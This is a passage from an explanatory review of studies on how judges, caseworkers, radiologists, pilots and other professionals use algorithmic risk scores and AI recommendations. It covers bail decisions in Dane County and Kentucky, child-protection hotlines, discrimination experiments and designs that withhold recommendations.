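The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system if someone told them about it. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment. The 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany, and each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or played a game in which they could repay a loan. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well.

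Gaudeul and colleagues compared three groups. One decided without AI, one had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and one had a "generic" AI that favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. They explicitly warned the third group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much importance it gave to gender and nationality.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, they still favoured Germans but no longer favoured women. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians.

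Participants did not follow either system closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They rejected so much of the advice that they earned no more than people without AI, but they still picked up the generic AI's biases.

Money may explain part of this. In the researchers' tests, the generic AI predicted performance correctly in about 91% of cases, compared with 85% for the fair AI, and professionals earned a bonus for choosing good performers. Some may have understood the warning and decided that the bonus mattered more than fairness. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

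Gaudeul and colleagues say that professionals overrode the fair AI to favour the kinds of applicant they preferred. But these preferences influenced their choices by about the same amount with a fair AI, a generic AI or none. This is mildly reassuring, since the AI did not give people a new way to act on their prejudices, although it did not reduce the effect of those prejudices either.

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight partly to protect fundamental rights. EU Policy Lab (2025), also part of the Commission, concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

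### Do laboratory decisions show what officials do?

No one went to jail because of a decision made in these experiments. Green and Chen's participants evaluated 30 defendants or loan applications in about 19 minutes, including the instructions and surveys, and never had to justify a decision to a lawyer, a newspaper or a victim. They also had no training in the law, which defines what judges may consider. A judge who has thought for years about liberty and public safety might not change their priorities because of a risk score.

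Green and Chen accept that their results do not directly show how experts behave, but they argue that expertise offers less protection than people assume. In earlier studies, judges showed many of the same cognitive and racial biases as lay people, and financial professionals were more prone to some of them. Lay participants in Green and Chen's previous experiments also responded to risk scores in racially uneven ways that resembled the behaviour of real judges. Bail decisions also often take only a few minutes.

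Judges are prone to framing effects, which is a good reason to take the result seriously, but not to trust its size. A score might widen the racial gap by two points, by ten or not at all. The experiment with 340 judges answers the objection about lay people but not the one about simulated cases, and the same is true of the hiring and banking professionals. Officials may also dislike a score and ignore it, which would limit both its benefits and its effect on their priorities.

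Green and Chen also argue that records of real decisions, though better evidence, become available only after a system has affected many people. They want governments to test a score on lay people first, then test it on experts in a laboratory, and then study how officials use it. A test with lay people can't show that a score is safe for judges to use, but it can reveal a problem before anyone is jailed because of it.

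## What happened when judges and caseworkers were given risk scores?

Some courts and child protection agencies have used risk scores on real cases while researchers recorded the results. These studies avoid the main weakness of simulations, because the officials knew their decisions could send someone to jail or leave a child in danger.

### A judge in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court, or to demand cash bail. From 2017 to 2019, the county tested the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that calculates three scores from the person's criminal history and age. Two scores run from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and the other for the risk of committing a new crime. The third is a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime. A formula combines the scores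 with other considerations, such as the county's resources, and recommends either a signature bond or cash bail.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in which clerks calculated risk scores for every case but gave the judge a printout only when the case number was even. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and lawyers sometimes described the defendant's job, family and ties to the area.

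The printout barely changed how harsh the judge was. In the first year's data, the judge chose a signature bond for 705 of 948 people with the printout (74.4%) and 705 of 943 without it (74.8%).

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), the judge went against the tool's recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases, usually by being more lenient. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). Most of the agreement therefore didn't depend on seeing the recommendation, since the judge would have agreed with the tool in roughly 70% of cases without it.

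Ben-Michael and colleagues then looked at two kinds of error: demanding cash bail from someone who would not have committed a new crime on a signature bond, and giving a signature bond to someone who does commit one. Nobody can observe the first kind directly, but because the printouts went to an essentially random half of cases, the researchers could estimate how they changed the number of errors. The judge agreed with the tool slightly more often when given a printout, but neither kind of error changed significantly, and neither did the total.

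If the court had followed the tool, it would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail. Whether that makes the tool worse than the judge depends on how bad unnecessary bail is compared with a release that ends in a new crime. The judge clearly did better if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad. By the threshold formula for flood warnings, someone who put the ratio at 1.78 would demand bail only when the chance of a new crime exceeded 64%. At lower ratios, the data don't settle which did better. The tool alone did not clearly do better than the judge at any ratio that Ben-Michael and colleagues tried, from 0.01 to 100.

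They also looked at when the judge should see the printout. The best rule they found was to show it only for people with the violence flag and fairly high scores for both other risks. Even that would have lowered the error rate by only about one percentage point.

The researchers also gave the tool's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to choose between bail and release. It also chose bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did. Llama 3 is far weaker than the models of late 2026, so we can't infer from this result how those would perform. Llama 3 also didn't have the police officer's account or the lawyers' statements.

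The printout may have affected men and women differently. The counts that Imai and colleagues published give these shares of people released on a signature bond:

| | Without printout | With printout |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 79% | 84% |
| Men | 74% | 72% |

The gap between men and women grew from about 5 points to 12, although the tool doesn't use gender. Imai and colleagues call this suggestive. The data include only 400 women, so chance could explain it. They found little effect on racial differences.

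All these results come from interim data on about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method. The trial also evaluated only one judge, as Grimon and Mills (2025) point out in *Better Together*. Another judge might have followed the printout closely or ignored it.

### Kentucky adds a recommendation to its score

The Dane County printout contained both scores and a recommendation, so the trial can't separate their effects. A change in Kentucky law made it possible to separate them. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*, the state has used a formula to assess defendants' risk before trial since 1976. The version in use from March 2011 gave each defendant 0 to 24 points. Court officers described the case to a judge by phone and could mention whether the defendant's risk was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24).

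In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges not require money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The method of calculating risk stayed the same. If recommendations affect judges' decisions only by giving them information about risk, the law should have changed very little.

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) examined about 131,000 cases from before and after the law changed. Before the change, judges released 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The new law raised that share by about 15 percentage points, while the share for high-risk defendants, who had no recommendation, hardly changed.

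Part of this rise could have come from the risk levels, because the law also required judges to consider them, which had been optional. To separate the two effects, Albright compared defendants just either side of each boundary between risk levels. Only the label changes between low and moderate, but the recommendation also changes between moderate and high. The table shows how many percentage points more often judges waived money bail for defendants just below each boundary than for those just above it.

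| Boundary | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Low and moderate | 7.9 | 9.9 |
| Moderate and high | 6.5 | 12.7 |

The first row suggests that judges were already using the labels in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 divided by 9.9). In the second row, the difference grew by 6.2 percentage points. After allowing for judges who had started to use the labels, Albright attributes between 4.6 and 6.2 points to the recommendation itself. Since 16% of defendants just above the boundary avoided money bail, that effect is an increase of 30% to 40%.

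The recommendation also affected cases in which the label could have given the judge almost no new information. Before the law, judges waived money bail for 66% of defendants who faced only a minor charge and had no previous convictions, missed court dates or other risk factors. That share rose by about 15 percentage points after the law.

### Why a recommendation can matter when it contains no news

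Albright's explanation is that judges want to avoid blame. In this model, a judge weighs two ways a decision could hurt their own reputation. Setting money bail hurts it if the defendant ends up in jail, and release hurts it if the defendant commits a crime or doesn't come back to court.

Suppose money bail has a 50% chance of leaving a defendant in jail, and the judge rates that harm at 10. The expected harm is 5. Release has a 20% chance of leading to trouble, and the judge rates the blame that would follow at 40, so the expected harm of release is 8. The judge therefore requires money bail. If a recommendation to release halves the blame, the expected harm of release falls to 4 and the judge releases the defendant, while still thinking the risk is 20%.

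Some anecdotal evidence supports this. Albright cites reports that New York judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, people called for a district attorney's removal over the low bail set for a man who went on to kill, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment.

The Kentucky data show that recommendations did more than inform judges, but they don't show that blame was why judges changed their decisions. Judges may have changed them because the legislature had told them what it wanted, which many judges would consider a good reason in itself. Judges also had to give a reason for rejecting a recommendation. A few words on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough, but a judge with many calls to get through may have preferred to avoid it.

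If blame does explain the effect, judges should also follow recommendations to be harsh, but the evidence that they do is weaker. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova) describes a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) of sentencing in Maryland, where officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. Judges became more lenient when a mistake made the recommendation for a violent offence too low, but they tended to discount recommendations that were too high. The Dane County judge also rejected many recommendations for being too harsh. Albright cites research by Hausman (2024) on US immigration detention, where releases fell by 50% after the authorities removed recommendations to release people, although the risk predictions changed at the same time. Judges and officials may use a lenient recommendation as permission to do what they already thought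 reasonable. However, the three settings are very different, and one involves a single judge.

### Did fewer people go to jail?

Changing a judge's bail decision doesn't always change whether someone is in jail. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that Kentucky's release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67% after the state made risk assessment mandatory. If judges had followed every recommendation, it would have risen by 37 percentage points.

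That is much smaller than the 15-point rise in release without money bail. The two figures may cover different cases, but the gap also arises because many defendants under the old system had paid their bail and gone home. Waiving the payment saved them money but didn't change whether they were released.

Fogliato and colleagues report similar disappointments elsewhere. Simulations had suggested that risk scores would bring sharp, lasting reductions in the number of people in jail. Studies of real courts, including Stevenson and Doleac's work on sentencing in Virginia, suggest that such reductions are rare, largely because judges differ so much in how closely they follow the scores.

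Judges can also follow the same recommendation unevenly. In slides on the Kentucky research, Albright reports that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. Fogliato and colleagues, citing a 2019 version of that research, report that judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more. This difference between counties can widen the racial gap across a state, and training each judge to treat Black and white defendants alike would not prevent that, because white defendants are more likely to come before the judges who follow the recommendations more.

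### A hotline that displayed the wrong scores

Fogliato and colleagues studied a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a software fault created a test that an ethics board would not have approved. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, the hotline's call workers decide whether to send an investigator. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that uses hundreds of administrative records about a family to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. If a child's score for risk of removal from home is 18 or more, the tool displays a flag, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

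The county later discovered that some database searches had wrongly returned zeros, which distorted the scores. Of 10,946 referrals, the displayed score was too low in 53%, too high in 24% and correct in 22%. Most of the errors were small, but the flag was missing in 1,958 of the 2,849 referrals that should have had one.

Workers paid attention to the tool. After it was introduced, they investigated 77% of the referrals that deserved a flag, up from 65%, and 49% of the others, down from 61%. But they investigated the highest-risk referrals at about the same rate whether or not the flag appeared. More generally, they were more likely to investigate a referral whose displayed score was too low than one with the same true score displayed correctly. Those investigations led more often to services for the family or to a reopened case, so the extra ones seem to have been worthwhile.

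This is good evidence that workers did not follow the score blindly, but weaker evidence that they could spot errors. The fault did not affect families at random, as Fogliato and colleagues stress, so families whose scores were too low may have been in more danger than their correct scores would have suggested. Workers who responded to what the caller said would then have investigated more of these families, even if they never suspected the score was wrong. This protects children as well as spotting the error would, but only when the call reveals the danger.

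The tool also made mistakes in the other direction, wrongly displaying a flag in 41 cases. Workers investigated these more often than similar cases without a flag, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. An earlier paper, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), had concluded that workers were less likely to follow wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval to reject them. The later analysis is more cautious and suggests that the approval rule may have led workers to conduct some unnecessary investigations, but 41 cases are too few to be confident in either conclusion.

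### Who did the hotline investigate?

Fogliato and colleagues also compared investigation rates across groups. For the last column of the table, they estimated what would have happened if the county had automatically investigated the referrals with the highest displayed scores, keeping the total number of investigations the same.

| Share investigated | Before the tool | Workers with the tool | Tool alone |
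|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals with a Black child | 68% | 62% | 66% |
| Other referrals | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| Poorer neighbourhoods | 66% | 58% | 65% |
| Other neighbourhoods | 61% | 57% | 54% |

The racial gap was 9 points both before the tool and with it, but would have been 15 points if the tool had decided alone. Workers kept the gap down by also relying on other information, which weakened the score's effect. They responded to the score in the same way for all children, rather than rejecting high scores more often for Black children.

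The estimate for the tool alone uses the faulty scores, so a working tool might have produced a different gap. Equal rates also aren't necessarily fair if children in one group are in more danger. But even at the same level of assessed risk, workers investigated referrals with Black children more often than other referrals, both before and after the tool was introduced. So human judgment kept the tool from making the disparity larger but didn't remove it.

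### A trial that measured harm to children

The hotline study could measure only what the agency did next, but a randomised trial by Grimon and Mills measured what happened to the children. The trial ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children whom callers had reported to child protection.

Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. They had the capacity to investigate about 30% of referrals. For a random half of households, they could consult a score from 1 to 20, which predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years. The tool summarised the family's history with the agency, most of which workers could look up themselves. It contained nothing about the new allegation and made no recommendation. Using it was optional, but workers noted the score in at least 73% of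 cases where they could see it.

Grimon and Mills then matched the children to hospital records from the whole state. The table shows the main results.

| | Without tool | With tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury admissions per 1,000 children | 166 | 132 | 0.068 |
| Children in the worst 1% for harm | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.004 |
| Average harm index, in standard deviations | 0 | −0.05 | 0.046 |

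The harm index combines six kinds of hospital visit that doctors and researchers associate with abuse or neglect, including injuries, drug exposure and avoidable emergencies. All six became less common with the tool, though none of the changes was individually significant at the 5% level, so the evidence for an overall benefit is real but not overwhelming. The most striking row, on the worst 1%, comes from an analysis that Grimon and Mills did not plan in advance. They also found no clear change in how often callers reported the same children again.

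Surprisingly, workers achieved this without investigating more families. At each score, the chance of an investigation was almost the same with or without the tool, so an auditor who checked how often the teams investigated high-scoring children would have concluded that they were ignoring the tool.

Their choices nevertheless improved. Among children the teams decided not to investigate, later harm was lower when the tool was available, which suggests the teams left fewer endangered children without a visit. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without the tool.

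Grimon and Mills think the score changed what workers paid attention to. Teams with the tool more often mentioned siblings and custody in their meeting notes, and more often used words such as "new" and "prior" that place the allegation in the family's history. With that history already summarised, workers may have had more attention left for what had changed. The benefits came mostly in difficult cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. This explanation is plausible, but each change in wording was small, at about four percentage points. The score may also have worked partly by reminding workers to think about family history, whatever number it showed.

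A high score alone was also a poor reason to send an investigator. Some high-scoring families already had an open case or had recently been visited, so another visit would have added little. The score predicted how much danger a child was in, but the teams needed to know how much a visit would help.

### Racial disparities in the Colorado trial

Without the tool, teams investigated low-scoring Black children at a rate about 60 percentage points higher than other low-scoring children. With the tool, the rates were similar. Workers may have overestimated the danger to the Black children until they saw the low scores.

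Only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Grimon and Mills also found that differences in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income roughly halved, but these changes were not statistically significant. Earlier drafts reported a highly significant result because of a software error, which they have since corrected.

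The trial had no group in which decisions were based automatically on the tool alone, because that would have been illegal and impractical. Grimon and Mills estimated from the data that workers with the tool would have done better than automatic decisions on both harm and fairness. That estimate depends on more assumptions than the comparison between the two groups of children does.

Other evidence on such tools is weaker. Grimon and Mills describe a similar trial by Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2022) in another agency, which found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates. Partly because of the pandemic, the trial was too small to show whether children were better off.

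### Comparing how often officials disagree

None of these officials approved everything the system put in front of them. In the three places where the tool pointed to an action, they departed from it at very different rates:

| | Action the tool pointed to | Officials did otherwise | To do otherwise, they needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County | Cash bail or signature bond | Just over 30% | Nothing |
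| Kentucky | No money bail at low or moderate risk | Roughly half | A few words to a court officer |
| Allegheny County | Investigate the highest-risk referrals | 23% | A supervisor's approval, if the flag appeared |

Kentucky's high override rate largely reflects where the state put its threshold, so the table is not a ranking of how independently people decided. The law recommended release without money bail for about 90% of defendants, when judges had been granting it to about a third. Albright calculates that a cut-off below 4 points, instead of below 14, would have matched what judges were already doing. Judges would then have agreed with the recommendations far more often while making the same decisions.

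### What helps people correct a system?

Independent information seems to matter most. The child protection workers in both counties knew what the caller had just alleged, which the models didn't use. Workers in Allegheny County could also open the original records, which were correct even when the score was wrong. The car-parts merchants who improved on their company's forecasts for new products also had information that the forecasts didn't use.

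But a score doesn't always help someone who has independent information. The Dane County judge had plenty of it and did no better with the printout. One possible reason is that the printout summarised a short criminal record, which an experienced judge can read quickly, while the Colorado score summarised a long and disorganised family history that a team would otherwise have had to piece together in a meeting.

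Time may also matter, although none of these studies varied it. Kentucky judges made each decision in a few minutes by phone, and Albright notes that the defendant was not present. The Colorado teams were also busy, but they could spend longer on a hard case, and they had to agree unanimously. Grimon and Mills found that the tool improved fairness more in larger teams. Skitka's pairs of students made as many errors as students working alone. The social workers had a discussion to which each person could contribute, and this may be more useful than having a second person watch the same screen.

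In experiments by Skitka's group, people made fewer errors when they were held accountable for accuracy. Allegheny County's approval rule instead held workers accountable for departing from the system, which may have led to unnecessary investigations in some of the 41 wrongly flagged cases. A rule that requires approval only for closing a case also guards against workers wrongly dismissing high scores but doesn't protect children whose scores are wrongly low.

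Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the hotline workers also succeeded because many of them had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the raw records. This advantage may not last. Nobody has yet shown that workers who have always had a score on the screen would do as well when the score is wrong.

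## Is evidence without a recommendation better than a recommendation?

A display that leaves out the recommendation might help new workers learn to judge cases for themselves, because they would have to work through the evidence to reach a decision. It might also make them less likely to follow the system when it is wrong, but they would lose its advice in the many cases where it is right.

A flood desk could use any of these four displays:

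| Display | What the duty officer sees |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | No evacuation. |
| Recommendation with evidence | No evacuation, because the flood probability is 20% and the threshold is 50%. |
| Own judgment first | A question: would you evacuate? The recommendation and its reasons appear once the officer has answered. |
| Evidence for and against each option | Evacuate. For: a 20% chance of losing 8 million if people stay. Against: a certain cost of 1 million. The same for staying. No recommendation. |

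### The argument for withholding the recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues for the fourth display by imagining two friends with equally good judgment. Bluster always gives you an answer and defends it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives you evidence for and against it. Only three of more than 100 people surveyed during a talk preferred Bluster, yet most decision software works like Bluster.

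Miller thinks a recommendation fixes people's attention on one option and takes control away from them. Recommendations also fit badly with how experts decide. Experts usually start with a few options that come to mind, then look for evidence on each. In Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept every possibility open did not do much better. The best trainees settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it. A recommendation that comes only with supporting reasons does little to help people look for such evidence.

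As an example, Miller sketches a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It narrows seven possible diagnoses to three, and the doctor chooses which to examine. For basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, the tool lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and bleeding as evidence in favour, and its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against.

Miller recommends this approach only for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, where people have time to explore. Miller also concedes that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too, and that the approach is unlikely to reduce mental effort.

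### Learning from explanations

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested whether people learn more when they have to work out the answer themselves. Participants chose which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat. Each nutrition fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat, came up in three questions, and participants had help only on the second.

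Three experiments each tested a different display. The table shows learning as a share of the possible improvement, so someone who started at 50% and scored 0.34 would finish at 67%.

| Display | Learning with AI help | Learning with only "right" or "wrong" as feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation with explanation | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation with explanation | 0.12 | 0.16 |
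| Explanation only | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three displays helped people answer the question in front of them, but only the explanation without a recommendation significantly increased learning. A replication found the same. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people who were given an answer didn't need to think about the reasons for it.

These explanations were easy to use, because someone who reads that avocados are fatty can quickly work out which meal to pick. The AI was always right, so the experiments can't show whether people would have noticed a mistake. They also measured learning only within a single short session. People who enjoy mental effort learned more from the explanations (0.39) than people who enjoy it less (0.26).

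### A direct test with house prices

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested Miller's proposal with a system that was often wrong. They asked 302 people online to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price, based on six features such as age and location. One group saw the system's recommendation and the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence without the recommendation. The third saw evidence for and against all three price levels, also without a recommendation.

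The system calculated the weight of each piece of evidence for a high price as

log [P(feature | high price) / P(feature | not high price)]

and did the same for the other two prices. For example, if 60% of high-priced houses and 20% of other houses had a good location, the ratio would be 3, and a good location would count in favour of "high". A ratio below 1 gives a negative weight, which counts against.

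| | Answer with evidence | Evidence for a hidden answer | Evidence on all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the system when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with it when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Time taken | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

The Brier score penalises people for being confident in a wrong answer or doubtful about a right one. People shown evidence on all the answers scored slightly but significantly better than both other groups. They took no longer, which is evidence against the common worry that this kind of display slows people down. The group shown evidence for a hidden answer rejected far more good advice, probably because it is hard to use evidence without knowing what it supports.

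Misleading evidence can do as much damage as a wrong recommendation. For one house, the evidence favoured "medium" and counted strongly against "high". Le and colleagues report that all participants chose "medium", but the right answer was "high".

### How accurate must a system be to justify a recommendation?

Critics can reply that withholding a recommendation wastes much of the system's accuracy. The house-price experiment is a poor test of this, because Le and colleagues chose houses so that the system was wrong half the time, which favours any display that leads people to disagree with the system.

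Their figures allow a rough estimate of when a recommendation would be better. People shown evidence on all the answers disagreed with the system more often than people shown its answer, by about 7 percentage points when it was right and about 21 points when it was wrong. Suppose people behaved the same way with a more accurate system, and every extra rejection of a wrong answer led to the right one. The two displays would then produce equally many correct answers if the system was right 76% of the time, and the recommendation would do better above that. But people who rejected the system's answer had two others to choose from. If only half of the extra rejections of wrong answers led to the right one, the break-even point would fall to 61%.

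These figures are only a guide, because people would probably follow a system more often if they knew it was accurate. The figures also give every mistake the same weight. But they suggest that this experiment isn't a good enough reason for an organisation with a very accurate system to hide the system's recommendations. Miller accepts that recommendations may be the best approach for decisions made at scale.

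### Making people think first

One compromise is to keep the recommendation but make people think before they see it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this with 199 people online. Participants saw a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with less of it and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

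Some people immediately saw its recommendation and an explanation, in some cases with a confidence rating. Others first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button. The researchers call these three designs "cognitive forcing". Results for the three did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | Immediate recommendation | Think-first designs |
|---|---|---|---|
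| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Would like to use the system often (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the system complex (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The think-first designs made people better at rejecting wrong advice, but people with no AI did even better on meals where the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy was about the same with the think-first designs as with an immediate recommendation. Judging from the averages, people who had to think first were right slightly less often when the AI was right (about 67% compared with 72%). A think-first design is therefore most useful where following a wrong recommendation does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

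Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The dislike was mild, though. People found the think-first designs significantly more complex, but the differences in trust and willingness to use the system were not significant.

The study also found that people who enjoy mental effort benefited more on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement. Their accuracy when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%, while other people's rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. On the first part of the task, finding the right ingredient, both groups improved by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% for those who enjoy mental effort and from 9% to 26% for the others. Such a design would probably help most of an organisation's reviewers, though not equally on every task.

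### Pilots choosing where to land

Most of these participants had no special knowledge of the task. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) put 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator and gave them three reasons to divert to another airport. In an emergency, all the pilots had a table of nearby airports with the weather, runway conditions, flying time and remaining fuel. Eight pilots had only this table, and another eight also got recommended airports. A third group had no recommendations, but the system highlighted possible problems at each airport throughout the flight. The last group had these highlights during normal flight and recommendations in the emergency.

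In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport and the system recommended Hanover. Hanover looked like a good choice, but many other planes bound for Hamburg would be going there too, and the system did not account for traffic. The researchers had told the pilots that the AI used only the information in the table.

| Display | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 |
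| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Highlights throughout the flight | 4 of 8 |
| Highlights, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between the recommendations and the plain table was statistically significant. With eight pilots in each group, the experiment can't show whether highlights are safer than recommendations.

The highlights may have misled pilots too, since a display without a recommendation isn't neutral if its colours make one option look better. The system marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin, which was a good alternative to Hanover. Many pilots who considered the wet runways harmless still found the red hard to ignore, and one said it was why they looked at Hanover.

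Recommendations did not clearly save time either. When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, pilots who saw highlights followed by recommendations decided 82 seconds faster on average than those who saw recommendations alone, although this difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.073). Many of the pilots who had seen highlights had already picked an airport in case of an emergency, and the recommendation confirmed their choice, while pilots who saw only the recommendation had to check it before deciding.

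Thirty of the 32 pilots most valued having the information in one place. Seventeen found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. One captain compared a recommendation to a captain naming a preferred airport and then asking the first officer for objections. The first officer will just agree, so it is better to let the first officer speak first.

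*Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025) concludes from this and related studies that a recommendation can help but should come towards the end of the decision. This approach depends on people having done some useful thinking beforehand. Pilots who had prepared for an urgent landing could not use their plan when Hamburg closed, because they now needed an airport near their destination. Most of those given recommendations then considered the recommended airports, whether or not they had seen highlights earlier.

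### Why radiologists with two good sources did no better

People who are shown evidence without a recommendation have to combine it with what they already know. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how well 227 professional radiologists do this. They assessed chest X-rays from past patients under four conditions: the X-ray alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's history, or with both. The AI gave a probability for each disease or abnormality it looked for, but did not recommend a treatment. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had used.

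The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy against the average opinion of five specialists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test.

Patient history brought the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the specialists' verdict. AI predictions made no significant difference to accuracy on average, although the radiologists moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's. The predictions improved the radiologists' estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and made them worse when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, but made estimates worse when the radiologist was already confident that the patient didn't have the condition.

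To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how radiologists combine the two sources:

ln(final odds) = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × ln(odds before seeing the AI)

A perfect reasoner would set both b and d to 1 and count only what the AI's evidence added to their own reading. The radiologists underweighted the AI's evidence relative to their own reading, so b was smaller than d. They also treated the two as entirely separate, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

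Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow on the lung and puts the odds of pneumonia at 3 to 1, or 75%. The AI's prediction also favours pneumonia by a factor of 3. If the AI used separate evidence, the odds should rise to 9 to 1, or 90%. If it was responding to the same shadow, they should stay at 3 to 1, because raising them would count the shadow twice.

Double-counting explains how accurate predictions can make decisions worse. Someone who only gives the AI too little weight adjusts their judgment in the right direction but not far enough, so if their decision changes, it improves given the available evidence. If they also count the same evidence twice, they can adjust too far and abandon a decision that was right.

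This is a serious problem for Miller's proposal, which relies on people to combine evidence well. At the flood desk, an officer might see a high river gauge reading next to a 20% flood probability and raise the probability because of the reading. If the model had already used that reading, the officer would be counting it twice. The display would need to show which information the model had used.

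Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the best arrangement would give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's predictions with their own information, they should handle many more cases with AI help. The AI in this experiment was trained only on X-rays. An AI that also used patients' histories would leave radiologists with less to add.

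Experience may change how much weight people give to AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported at first, and 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or started checking less carefully. Patient mortality did not change.

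### When more facts only add confidence

A display full of evidence may also make reviewers overconfident. *Additional information*, an online text on decision-making, describes a 1973 study by Slovic of handicappers, who predict the results of horse races. From a list of 88 facts about the horses and their races, the handicappers chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 they most wanted. They predicted each race using five facts, then revised the prediction as they received more.

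With five facts, the handicappers picked the winner 17% of the time, better than the 10% expected from chance with ten horses. They thought they would be right 19% of the time, so their confidence was about right. With 40 facts, they were still right 17% of the time, but their confidence rose to over 30%.

The handicappers had asked for the most useful facts first, so the later ones were likely to add less. Many of those facts may also have overlapped, so the handicappers could have made the radiologists' mistake of treating each one as new evidence. Patient history was more useful to the radiologists because it contained things an X-ray can't show.

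Reviewers may also need different information at different stages of a decision. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) studied eight kinds of AI information about treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. These included unusual features of the case, what other doctors had done and a recommended plan. The researchers interviewed six intensive care teams and asked 25 physicians to think aloud as they decided how to treat complex cases.

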